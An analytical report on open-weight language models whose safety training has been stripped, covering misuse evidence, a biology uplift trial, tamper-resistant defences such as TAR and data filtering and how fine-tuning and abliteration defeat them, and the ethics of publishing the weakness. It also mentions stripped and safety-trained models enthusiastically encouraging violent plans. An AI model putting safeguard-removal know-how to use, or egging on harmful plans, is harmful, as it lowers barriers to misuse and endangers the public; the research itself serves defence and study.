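According to CBS News, the October report found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the tested models, except for a self-described Nazi who had taken a model with its guardrails removed, given it a persona and sold access to it as a chatbot. NPR also mentions a person in a chat room supporting the Islamic State group who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI, though a chat-room boast is weak evidence.

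The lack of known cases is not strong evidence of safety. A stripped model on a private computer leaves no record with a provider, and Hadley points out that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. But police who seize a suspect's computer can find the model on it, so if criminals commonly used stripped models, cases should begin to appear in court records.

### Search engines and coaching

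Much of what stripped models produce can be found with a search engine, and the smaller models in particular often contain less information than a good library. A common objection to warnings about stripped models is that anyone sufficiently motivated could find the same information by searching, and Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, defends his tool in much the same way. The pilot's search comparison is evidence against this as a general rule, but the organisation that ran it also campaigns on the issue, and its grades would be more convincing if outsiders had repeated the comparison.

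Hadley's main reply to the objection is that the danger lies more in a long conversation than in one decisive secret that would enable someone to build a weapon. A model that gives no technical help may still refine a plan, correct a mistake, remove a hesitation, or make a lonely person feel that somebody takes the project seriously. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, an American research consortium on counterterrorism, told NPR that he also worries more about encouragement than information. He described abliterated models that responded to violent plans with bubbly enthusiasm, and imagined the effect on someone with no other social connections.

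In the calculation, encouragement mainly increases the number of people who attempt a harm. Search engines don't praise their users, so comparing stripped models with search leaves out this effect. But nobody has measured how many people stripped models have pushed towards violence, and models with their safety training in place can also be encouraging, as was the closed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

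Privacy may matter more than either information or encouragement. A person who runs a stripped model at home avoids both a commercial provider's monitoring and the records a search engine keeps. This improves their chance of success by making them less likely to be caught.

Other specialists doubt that terrorists will gain much from the technology. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform what they can do, and that terrorists have historically favoured tools that are accessible, cheap, simple and adaptable. Hadley accepts most of this but believes it supports his own view, because a stripped frontier model on private hardware meets all of those criteria. At present, probably no single model can meet them all, because the most capable open models are too large for most private hardware and using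 a hosted service gives up the privacy.

### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a well-designed experiment, relevant to biological weapons, on how much AI adds to web search. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together served as a proxy for the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

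Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). With nine completions in total, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

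To get more out of the data, the researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. For the core sequence, it estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% success rate of the internet group, this gives a rough value for the added chance of success in the worked example:

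6.6% × 1.32 = 8.7%, an addition of about 2 percentage points

The ends of the range correspond to a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 9. For a typical single task of this kind, the researchers estimated a factor of about 1.4, and the range for that estimate also includes no effect.

People with AI did get further than the internet group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger proportion of the AI group reached the step. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. On another task, the models often supplied incorrect technical details. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

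The trial used closed models that had not been stripped, but they ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations on dangerous subjects. The result is therefore a fair guide to how much a stripped model of similar ability would have added in 2025, which was probably a modest amount. It is a much weaker guide to late 2026. If open models are three to nine months behind closed ones, the best of them are now more capable in general than any model the participants used, although that estimate of the gap comes from measurements of general ability and cyberattacks, not biology. There is no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

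The participants also had things that most would-be attackers lack, including a working laboratory and a stock of materials, but an attacker might have some training or more than eight weeks. Presumably very few people would attempt such an attack, so an estimate of the expected harm depends mostly on how many deaths the analyst assumes a successful attack would cause, and no laboratory trial can measure that number.

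### Legitimate uses

People also have good reasons to want models that don't refuse. Security testers, for example, have to imitate attackers. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that stripped models can help catch criminals, and Hunter suggested that the police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks.

Researchers run into the same obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues describe a team that studied online behavior by simulating people, including their toxic remarks. The team needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the remarks. Research into the dangers of AI sometimes requires weaker safeguards too. Hong and colleagues ran their trial without safety classifiers, and UK AISI and CAISI turned off the safeguards of the American models they compared with K3. A government institute can often get such access from a developer, but an independent researcher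 may have to use an open model and remove its refusals.

Safety-trained models needlessly refuse some questions about ordinary life. Lin and colleagues found 390 uncensored models whose descriptions mentioned medical advice or anatomy, and 237 that mentioned self-harm or mental health. They list these among the "malicious functionalities", but also note that medical questions touch on sensitive knowledge that safety-trained models are more likely to refuse to discuss. A nurse who asks about overdoses needs an answer, but a person in crisis who asks the same question may need a refusal, or at least a very different answer, which a stripped model is less likely to give.

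Kapoor and colleagues, like Weidmann, see a benefit in letting more people decide what a model may say, but they acknowledge that their framework does not weigh such benefits against marginal risk. On automated vulnerability detection, they write that even the provider of a closed model would struggle to tell legitimate customers from malicious ones, since both ask the model to find flaws in software. Refusing more of these requests would therefore hinder some defenders as well as attackers, while a stripped model helps both.

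## Safeguards designed to survive modification

The argument's fifth premise is that no model-level safeguard withstands modification. The failure of ordinary safety training is weak evidence for this, because developers never designed it to resist people who have the weights. Researchers have since built safeguards for that purpose. Most try to make it hard to undo a finished model's refusals or fill gaps in its knowledge. Data filtering instead keeps hazardous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it.

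Researchers judge a safeguard both by how harmful the model is after someone has tampered with it and by how much ordinary ability the model loses when the safeguard is added. The second measure is needed because a developer could prevent harmful use by making the model useless for everything. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that overwriting the weights with random noise would do this.

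### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model that already has some ordinary safeguard. The training program then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how harmful the altered version has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the program tries to minimise this quantity:

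a × (average harmfulness after simulated attacks) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The developer chooses the weights a and b. Raising a favours resistance, while raising b favours keeping the model useful. The technique borrows from meta-learning, in which researchers usually look for a starting point from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. TAR is meant to find one that makes harmful tasks hard to learn.

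The team applied TAR to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 in two ways. In the first, they tried to permanently remove the model's knowledge of certain subjects, a process called "unlearning". They measured the model's remaining knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that is closely related to dangerous information but not dangerous itself, and guessing gets about 25% right. The team then ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks on each model, including many that TAR had not simulated.

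The table gives average percentage scores. For the hazardous subjects, a lower score means a better defence. An earlier unlearning method was the best alternative in all three subjects.

| Subject | Hazardous subject, no defence | Best alternative, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
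| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After the attacks, the TAR models did little better than guessing on two of the three subjects, while the alternative had lost most of its effect. But TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, which is a large loss for a developer whose competitors give up no performance.

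In the second application, the team used TAR to protect refusal, with much smaller gains. After tampering, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model, so the safeguard was not much of an obstacle. TAR also lowered the model's score on a ten-point test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues presented their results as evidence that progress was possible, but acknowledged that the protection was weaker against some attacks that differed from the simulated ones.

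### Spreading refusal through the answer

In 2025, Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed changing refusals so that the model refuses throughout its answer, not just at the start. This fits the account that ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few words. A longer refusal might be harder to suppress than a short, formulaic apology because more of the answer depends on the decision to refuse.

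It is less clear that a longer refusal would have a more robust cause inside the model. Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal, worded differently, still seemed to share one control. If a longer refusal also depends on that control, suppressing it could remove the longer refusal as easily as a brief apology. The three comparisons of defences described below did not include this defence, so they provide no direct evidence for or against it.

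### What happened in outside tests

In 2024, a team led by Xiangyu Qi and Boyi Wei re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal activity on harmful material into noise. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team found that small changes in how they ran the tests overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. O'Brien and colleagues cite the 2024 work and a later benchmark as evidence that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable on unrelated tasks. They left TAR out of their own comparison partly for this reason, and partly because it takes a lot of computation and is delicate to run.

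Other defences have the same problem. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In tests by other people, the best results Casper and colleagues know of show resistance for only several hundred steps, each a small update of the weights. Developers test their defences against the attacks they have thought of, which are also the attacks they built the defences to stop.

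Until recently, defences were also hard to compare because each team used its own attacks and measures of harm. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) applied a common test to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR, as published by their developers. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering, two of which imitated a company innocently adapting a model to its own needs. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

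For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers searched for the most harmful result that lowered the model's score by no more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the harmfulness scores could be misleading. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, at least one kind of tampering pushed every model's harmfulness above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12 compared with the same Llama model without a defence. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the difference came from failures to answer in the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

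Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models, and found that none resisted all the attacks while preserving the models' abilities. Two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and attacks still made the models harmful. Four others barely changed average harmfulness on two of the three models. In a smaller set of trials, undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to make harmful as smaller ones from the same families, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

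The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack that used only a small share of harmful examples. In the best case, a carefully tuned defence reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence, in its published form, somewhat reduced the safety lost when a model was adapted for innocent purposes. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records and doesn't want to weaken its refusals by accident might therefore benefit somewhat. That would not help a developer who needs protection against people trying to remove the safeguard.

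### Two critical studies from May 2026

Zloczower and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures, based on a survey of 15 defences, 12 of them published since 2025. They sort the defences into two strategies. "Anchoring" tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" lets the model learn it, but is meant to make its general abilities collapse in the process, so that the attacker is left with a harmful but incompetent model.

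Both strategies require the developer to assume something about what the attacker will do. One defence might protect against changes of limited size, and another against a short simulated attack. The developer sets these limits before release, but the attacker can study the released model before deciding what to try and how much effort to spend. The attacker is therefore free to exceed the limits. Training the defence for longer doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker still acts after the developer.

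To test this, the researchers applied six of the defences to four models and attacked each combination in three variants, making 72 runs. In every run, the model ended more harmful than it was at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In one group of runs on Llama 3.1, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one, so the defences made practically no difference.

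In the one combination that did hold, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout. However, VAA also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the defended model scored 42.5% on a mixture of general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. On a Qwen model, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but the attack also cut the general score from 45.5% to 25.5%, so an attacker may not want the resulting model. This is roughly what a self-destructing defence should achieve, although the researchers classify VAA as an anchoring defence.

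The study used one set of harmful examples, ran each attack once, and measured ability on a sample of only 600 questions. It also tested only six of the 15 defences, so its explanation is better established for those than for the rest. Still, the result pointed the same way in all 72 runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The other critique, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), concentrates on TAR and on SEAM, a self-destructing defence. Before tampering, models with these defences complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests in nearly every test. Simple, well-known methods raised the figure to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test. TAR usually resisted these attacks better than SEAM, but again reduced general performance more. Llama 3.1 scored 68.0% on MMLU with no defence, 63.0%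 with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR.

Kuo and colleagues attribute the weakness to a mistaken assumption that an attacker must teach the model harmful behaviour. The model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pre-training, so the attacker may only need to get it to answer. The researchers added another stage of training to counter the attacks they had used. This made those attacks less successful, but no combination of defences restored a model to its original level of safety.

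This also helps to explain why unlearning has been disappointing. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them largely unchanged. If unlearning works in the same way, the model has mostly learned to behave as if it lacked the knowledge, and further training can bring the knowledge back. A developer who wants the model to truly lack the knowledge would have to intervene before the model learns it.

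### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of text and others on the same collection with documents related to biological threats removed. As in the TAR experiments, they targeted proxy knowledge, meaning specialised facts that are close to the dangerous ones but fairly harmless in themselves.

The filter worked in two stages, because checking several hundred million documents carefully would have been too slow. First, a program searched for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then separated hazardous biology from ordinary biology in the remaining documents. This second stage used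 less than 1% as much computation as training the main model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list caught. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase, and many of them were presumably harmless. A milder version used both stages for the final phase and discarded about half as many documents there.

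The researchers observed no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They caution that standard tests might miss other effects of removing so much text. The finding mainly concerns subjects unrelated to the filter, so a biologist who wants help with virology is more likely to notice the missing knowledge than a lawyer or a programmer.

To test whether the models would stay ignorant of the filtered material, the team fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of similar text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially better than models with post-training defences, and the team reports a more than tenfold advantage over earlier methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest post-training alternatives, which scrambles a model's internal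 processing of harmful material.

This is the best published result against the fifth premise, but the 10,000-step figure comes from the team that built the models. Stephen Casper was joint lead author of this study and led the review of open technical problems, and Kyle O'Brien worked on both, so the review's favourable assessment of filtering is not independent. The review's warning about defences that look strong in their developers' tests also applies here. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of tampering would probably recover more than theirs did.

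The models were also much weaker than current ones. The team stopped training the unfiltered model once it could answer half of the WMDP biology questions, and did not give any of the models the usual training in following instructions. Measuring how much biology the models knew was difficult because a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore had to exclude questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology. It is uncertain whether the result would carry over to a much larger model that can reason at length and use tools.

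As well as filtering out hazardous documents, the team tried teaching the model falsehoods by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite those documents with incorrect information and adding the results to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the topic to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

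### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned in training if the prompt supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Data filtering leaves the general ability to read and reason intact. This ability keeps the model useful, but it also works on hazardous documents.

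Many AI products can now search the web and automatically add what they find to the prompt. If the missing facts are easy to find, filtering may therefore protect much less than a test without search would suggest. But the user could then also have found them without the model, so the marginal risk may be small. The model still helps the user understand and apply the material.

A filtered model may also be worse at finding the right documents. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for specialised information more effectively than novices, and that the same may be true of language models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If filtered models do search less effectively, filtering would still offer some protection when they have web access.

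Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely stopped them from using hazardous passages in the prompt and made them more resistant to some other attacks. The two methods complement each other because filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of the model, while circuit breaking interferes with the use of that knowledge when someone supplies it. No combination withstood the strongest attack tested. Circuit breaking has the same weakness as other post-training defences, so the protection it adds will probably not last against a determined attacker who holds the weights.

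### A weaker result, and the limits of filtering

The evidence from a commercially developed model is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found one implementation of data filtering ineffective in worst-case testing of gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering's success may depend on how it is implemented.

The difference between the two findings could come from the quality of the filter, the amount of hazardous text that got through, or the model itself. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether a larger model learns more from the few documents that a filter misses, and whether it can work out hazardous facts from harmless ones. It is hard to tell which factors matter because developers' documents often omit how much data they removed and how much computation they used to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements from several leading developers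 and found that none explained precisely what the developer had filtered or how it had checked the result.

Mistakes in filtering are also expensive to correct. A developer may discover that the filter was too weak only after the model has finished training, and may then have to train it again from the beginning. To correct refusal training, a developer can change the examples and repeat a comparatively short stage of training.

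Filtering seems to work best on specialised knowledge. The facts behind a difficult laboratory technique are precise and appear in a small fraction of all documents. A model that has never seen them can't easily guess them, and an attacker has to teach them one by one. But the filter may need to cover a whole field. Casper and colleagues report that removing entire scientific or engineering domains has produced more durable safeguards than removing narrow topics, possibly because a model can reconstruct a narrow topic from the surrounding material. A broader filter also removes more knowledge that legitimate users could use.

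Filtering training data seems less effective against toxic language, which requires no particular facts. Two other research teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. The teams suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models and found that filtering gave no consistent advantage under fine-tuning. They suspect that the teams' explanation applies to general tendencies, which a model can display without exact knowledge, but not to scientific facts.

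A model's willingness to comply is also a general tendency, learned from many ordinary requests, that its users rely on for everything they ask. There is no set of training documents a developer could remove to make the model help with recipes but permanently refuse to help with fraud. Filtering training data can therefore limit what a model knows after its safety training is removed, but it can't prevent the removal.

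Hacking falls in between. Much of the knowledge is precise, as it is in biology, but defenders need nearly all of it. To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit it, and the same documents explain both. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. This leaves a large gap in the protection. Filtering also can't prevent most fraud, because fraud usually takes little specialised knowledge.

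### What counts as success

Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude from their threat model attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original cost of pre-training, because they could train their own model without the safeguard. At the other extreme, abliteration removes ordinary refusal for a few dollars. A tamper-resistant safeguard succeeds to the extent that it raises the cost of removal from the bottom of this range towards the top without making the model much less useful to other users.

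Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is not very much by this measure. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 if each processor rented for $3 an hour. They accept that someone who can manage 100 steps can usually manage several thousand more at little extra cost.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the text itself to be the greater obstacle for an attacker. They withheld the documents their filter had removed, which would have been a convenient starting point. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its documents and questions, and from this O'Brien and colleagues infer that a suitable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. The estimate is uncertain because much of the relevant text is public and nobody knows how carefully an attacker would have to select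 it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding the data is a meaningful bottleneck.

The cost of restoring a filtered subject also has to deter people who would publish the restored model. If it cost $50,000, very few people would pay for their own copy, but once one person paid and published the result, everyone else could have it for nothing. Hundreds of hobbyists have removed ordinary refusal from models and given away the results. Far fewer people would presumably spend a large sum to teach a model about biological weapons and then publish it, and those with the expertise to assemble the training text need the model's help least.

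A safeguard that makes safety training more expensive to remove can therefore protect the public even though a well-funded laboratory could still afford to remove it. To claim success, a developer would have to show that removal remains too expensive for anyone likely to share the modified model. The evidence would have to come from tests by people who did not design the safeguard and were free to choose their own methods.

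## The case for and against discovering and publishing the weakness early

When researchers published the first papers on removing refusal in October 2023, open-weight models were far less capable than they are in 2026. That was arguably a good time to find the weakness, since misuse of a weak model does limited damage and developers can fix a fault before they build stronger models. But developers still have no safeguard that reliably survives tampering, and people now use the published methods on much more capable models.

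### Learning from weak models

Two OpenAI policy statements make the general argument for learning from early failures. *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommends deploying less powerful versions of the technology first, to minimise situations where developers have "one shot to get it right". *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 post, calls this "iterative deployment". The company releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies what it learns to the next one.

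Applied to stripped models, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Early models are weak.* People who strip and misuse them can do only limited damage.
2. *Their failures are instructive.* Developers and governments find out something they would not have worked out in advance.
3. *The lesson comes in time.* They find it out before much stronger models exist.

The case for early publication also assumes that someone will act on the lesson and that the failure won't recur in stronger models.

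The argument assumes gradual progress, because a weak model's failures reveal little about a system that is suddenly far more powerful. OpenAI says in a post that it once expected such a jump, so it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The company's account of how it came to favour early release therefore warrants some caution, though the argument doesn't depend on it.

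There is fairly good evidence that early models stripped of their safety training did limited damage. Lermen and colleagues, who had stripped the largest Llama 2 model, thought the models of the time had limited potential for misuse, and cited work by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI on biological attacks. The main exception is sexual material, which doesn't require a capable model to produce.

The failure also taught many people that safety training was easier to remove than they had thought. RLHF, or training on human preferences, is a standard way to teach refusal, and Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* observed that most people would have expected Llama 2's safety training to be harder to get around. The writer had expected it to take a few months of research. Meta also seems to have said little publicly about this possibility. Its Llama 2 paper describes the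 safety training and testing in detail but, as Lermen and colleagues point out, does not discuss the threat of someone fine-tuning the model to undo that training.

Publishing the weakness early also gave developers nearly three years' notice before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model that can attack weakly defended company networks.

### Limited damage, lasting know-how

The problem with this argument is that it assumes the failure stays with the weak model. A weak model limits the damage people can do with it, but they can apply what they learn from removing its safety training to stronger models. Arditi and colleagues developed their method on models that are now old, and others have since applied it to models from 2026. Hobbyists also gained software, experienced redistributors and an audience, all of which remained useful after Llama 2 became obsolete.

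Developers can contain some early failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use, in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the training, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It could contain the failure because it still controlled the model, whereas the developer of an open-weight model loses that control once the weights are released.

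It also matters whether a failure is peculiar to one model or comes from how developers generally build models. Someone who exploits a peculiarity loses the advantage when the developer fixes it. Refusal training is a general practice, so both attackers and developers could apply what they learned from one model to the next.

A later discovery would not necessarily have been better. If nobody had noticed the weakness until 2026, developers might have relied on trained refusal when they released models as capable as K3, and the first models stripped of their safety training would have been far more useful to criminals. The lasting know-how is a reason against early discovery only if developers and governments wasted the time they gained.

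### Whether anyone acted on the lesson

Lermen and colleagues recommended that developers evaluate the risks from fine-tuning before deciding to release a model's weights. At least one large developer, OpenAI, came to accept a similar view and act on it. In its 2025 post, the company wrote that a developer sharing weights should consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. Later that year, it adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss before publishing the model.

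There is much less evidence of this elsewhere. As Hadley noted, developers of major open-weight models don't seem to publish attempts to remove their own models' safeguards. They may run such tests privately, but outsiders can't tell whether the results affect their decisions.

Developers could have drawn two lessons from the 2023 papers. The first is that safeguards in the weights need to be stronger, which researchers have worked on with limited success so far. The second is that a developer shouldn't count on trained refusal when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Developers could have applied the second lesson as soon as they read the papers, because it requires no technical advance.

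OpenAI also cautions that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This is a better reason to test each model before release than to assume that results from earlier models no longer apply. A developer could still cite it to defend a new kind of safety training, since an attack on Llama 2 does not prove that the new training will fail.

### What the researchers released and withheld

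Lermen and colleagues considered the risk that someone might cause harm by getting hold of their altered model or repeating their work. They kept the weights private and took standard precautions against theft. To make the work harder to repeat, they withheld their training data and exact methods, and offered their set of harmful test questions only on request. They still published the type of fine-tuning, the cost and the results, arguing that developers cannot take back a released model and that future models will probably have much more dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

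Arditi's team was more open. They announced the refusal direction in an April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, with a working demonstration, and later released the code with the paper. The paper then appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

The post argues that disclosure created no new risk because researchers had already shown that fine-tuning could cheaply undo safety training, and because every model in the study had a public base version with no safety training. The team hoped that the result would inform decisions about whether to release more powerful models and motivate better safety training. The paper concedes that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusal, but maintains that this doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights. It also argues that policymakers need a scientific consensus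 on the limits of safety training.

The argument from base models is sound for the models in the study, but it doesn't apply when a developer publishes only the safety-trained version. Even when a base model is available, most users would have to train it to follow instructions before it was much use to them. Some hobbyists had already done this training.

The team that used fine-tuning, the more expensive method, withheld more. Fine-tuning needs a set of harmful examples, which its makers can keep private. Abliteration needs no harmful answers, and once the researchers had described the finding, a competent programmer could probably have worked out the rest. Withholding the code might have delayed imitators only briefly, and the team would have had to withhold the finding itself to prevent imitation altogether.

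In a later review of the post, the project's supervisor wrote that he had thought publication was clearly fine, because anyone who really wanted a model without safety training could already fine-tune one. He now says he underestimated demand. By his count, about 5,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and three of these have more than 100,000 downloads. He attributes the demand to the method being easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and to the libraries and tutorials others made for it.

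He still believes that stripped models would have been available without the paper. He writes that it probably made more people aware that safeguards in open models are fragile, but he doesn't know whether this changed anything. He thinks its largest effect was on research, because it has more than 400 citations, inspired at least some work at all the leading AI companies, and drew people into studying models' inner workings. He is judging his own project, so his favourable conclusions deserve less weight than his admission about demand.

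### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more general way to judge such decisions. They ask whether publishing a piece of research will help people misuse a technology more than it helps others protect against misuse. The answer depends on what each side would have known anyway and how well it can apply the new knowledge. It also depends on whether an effective defence exists and can reach the people or systems that need it.

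Publication makes the most difference to attackers who could not have discovered the method but can follow a description of it, such as hobbyists with some programming experience. It matters less for very skilled attackers, who may find the method unaided, and for very unskilled ones, who can't use it even after reading the paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. A software company that learns of a flaw can usually write a patch and send it to its customers, who have good reason to install it. Researchers therefore commonly tell the company privately, allow time for repairs, and then publish.

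A period of secrecy about the weakness in refusal training would have had no obvious end, because no patch could fix models that had already been released. Even if Meta had invented a perfectly tamper-resistant safeguard in 2024, it could have used it only in new models, and someone who wanted a stripped model would have kept the old one.

On these criteria, the October 2023 papers look easier to justify publishing than the 2024 finding behind abliteration. Hobbyists already knew how to make uncensored models by fine-tuning, but many developers and officials apparently did not realise how little effort it took, so defenders learned more from the papers than attackers did. Abliteration was new to both groups, but attackers could use it at once, while defenders had no technical remedy.

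But there are other defences besides a technical remedy. A developer can decline to release a dangerous model, or test what the model can do without its refusals, and a government can require such tests. Developers and governments can learn about the weakness from published research as easily as hobbyists can. Both research teams were in effect betting that better decisions about future releases would outweigh the help they gave to attackers. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are some evidence for that bet, but there is little other evidence.

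### What secrecy would have changed

Publishing the fine-tuning papers probably did very little to spread the techniques. Hobbyists were already publishing uncensored models and sharing what they knew by April 2023, six months before the papers appeared. If the researchers had not published, the hobbyists would presumably have continued, and developers would have had less reliable evidence of the problem.

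The case for secrecy is stronger for abliteration, because the method came directly from a published finding and there is no evidence that hobbyists were about to discover it. Still, researchers had already found directions for other concepts inside language models. In his review, the supervisor says he took it almost for granted that most concepts correspond to directions. He also says the result began as a fallback when the project's original plan ran into trouble. Somebody else might well have found it within a year or two, though that is a guess.

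How much harm publication caused depends heavily on when somebody else would have published the method. Suppose the team had said nothing and somebody else had published it in April 2026. Publication would then have caused only the additional stripped models that people made between April 2024 and April 2026, because after that people would have had the method anyway. The extra harm would fall in years when open models could do less than they can now, which favours early publication. If nobody else would have found the method, the harm from publication would also include any harm people do with abliterated models in 2030.

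Shevlane and Dafoe argue, however, that researchers shouldn't justify publishing on the grounds that a colleague would otherwise have revealed the same thing. That prediction may be accurate, but everyone in the field could make it about everyone else, and then nobody would hold anything back. They do count independent discovery outside the scientific community. By that standard the fine-tuning papers have a good defence, because hobbyists found the method themselves in April 2023. The defence of the abliteration paper is much weaker, because it rests on the claim that such people would have found that method too.

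Without abliteration, many of its users would probably have downloaded a model whose safety training had been removed by fine-tuning. The paper may therefore have changed how people made such models more than whether the public could get one. It could still have increased harm by making them quicker to produce and less damaged, and by letting more people make them.

### A finding, a tutorial and a tool

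Shevlane and Dafoe describe a range of forms in which researchers can share a result, from a general insight to an easy-to-use tool. The closer a publication is to a tool, the less skill people need to use it, so it helps more people misuse the technology.

The history of abliteration is consistent with this, since the finding alone evidently did not let everybody remove safety training. The method was public from the April 2024 post onward, but the number of people publishing stripped models rose sharply only after Heretic automated the work 19 months later.

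The finding also helped defenders the most, because it helped explain why safety training is so easily undone and researchers have used it to try to build better safeguards. A tutorial adds much less for specialists who have read the paper, but it can help students and independent researchers who would struggle with the paper alone.

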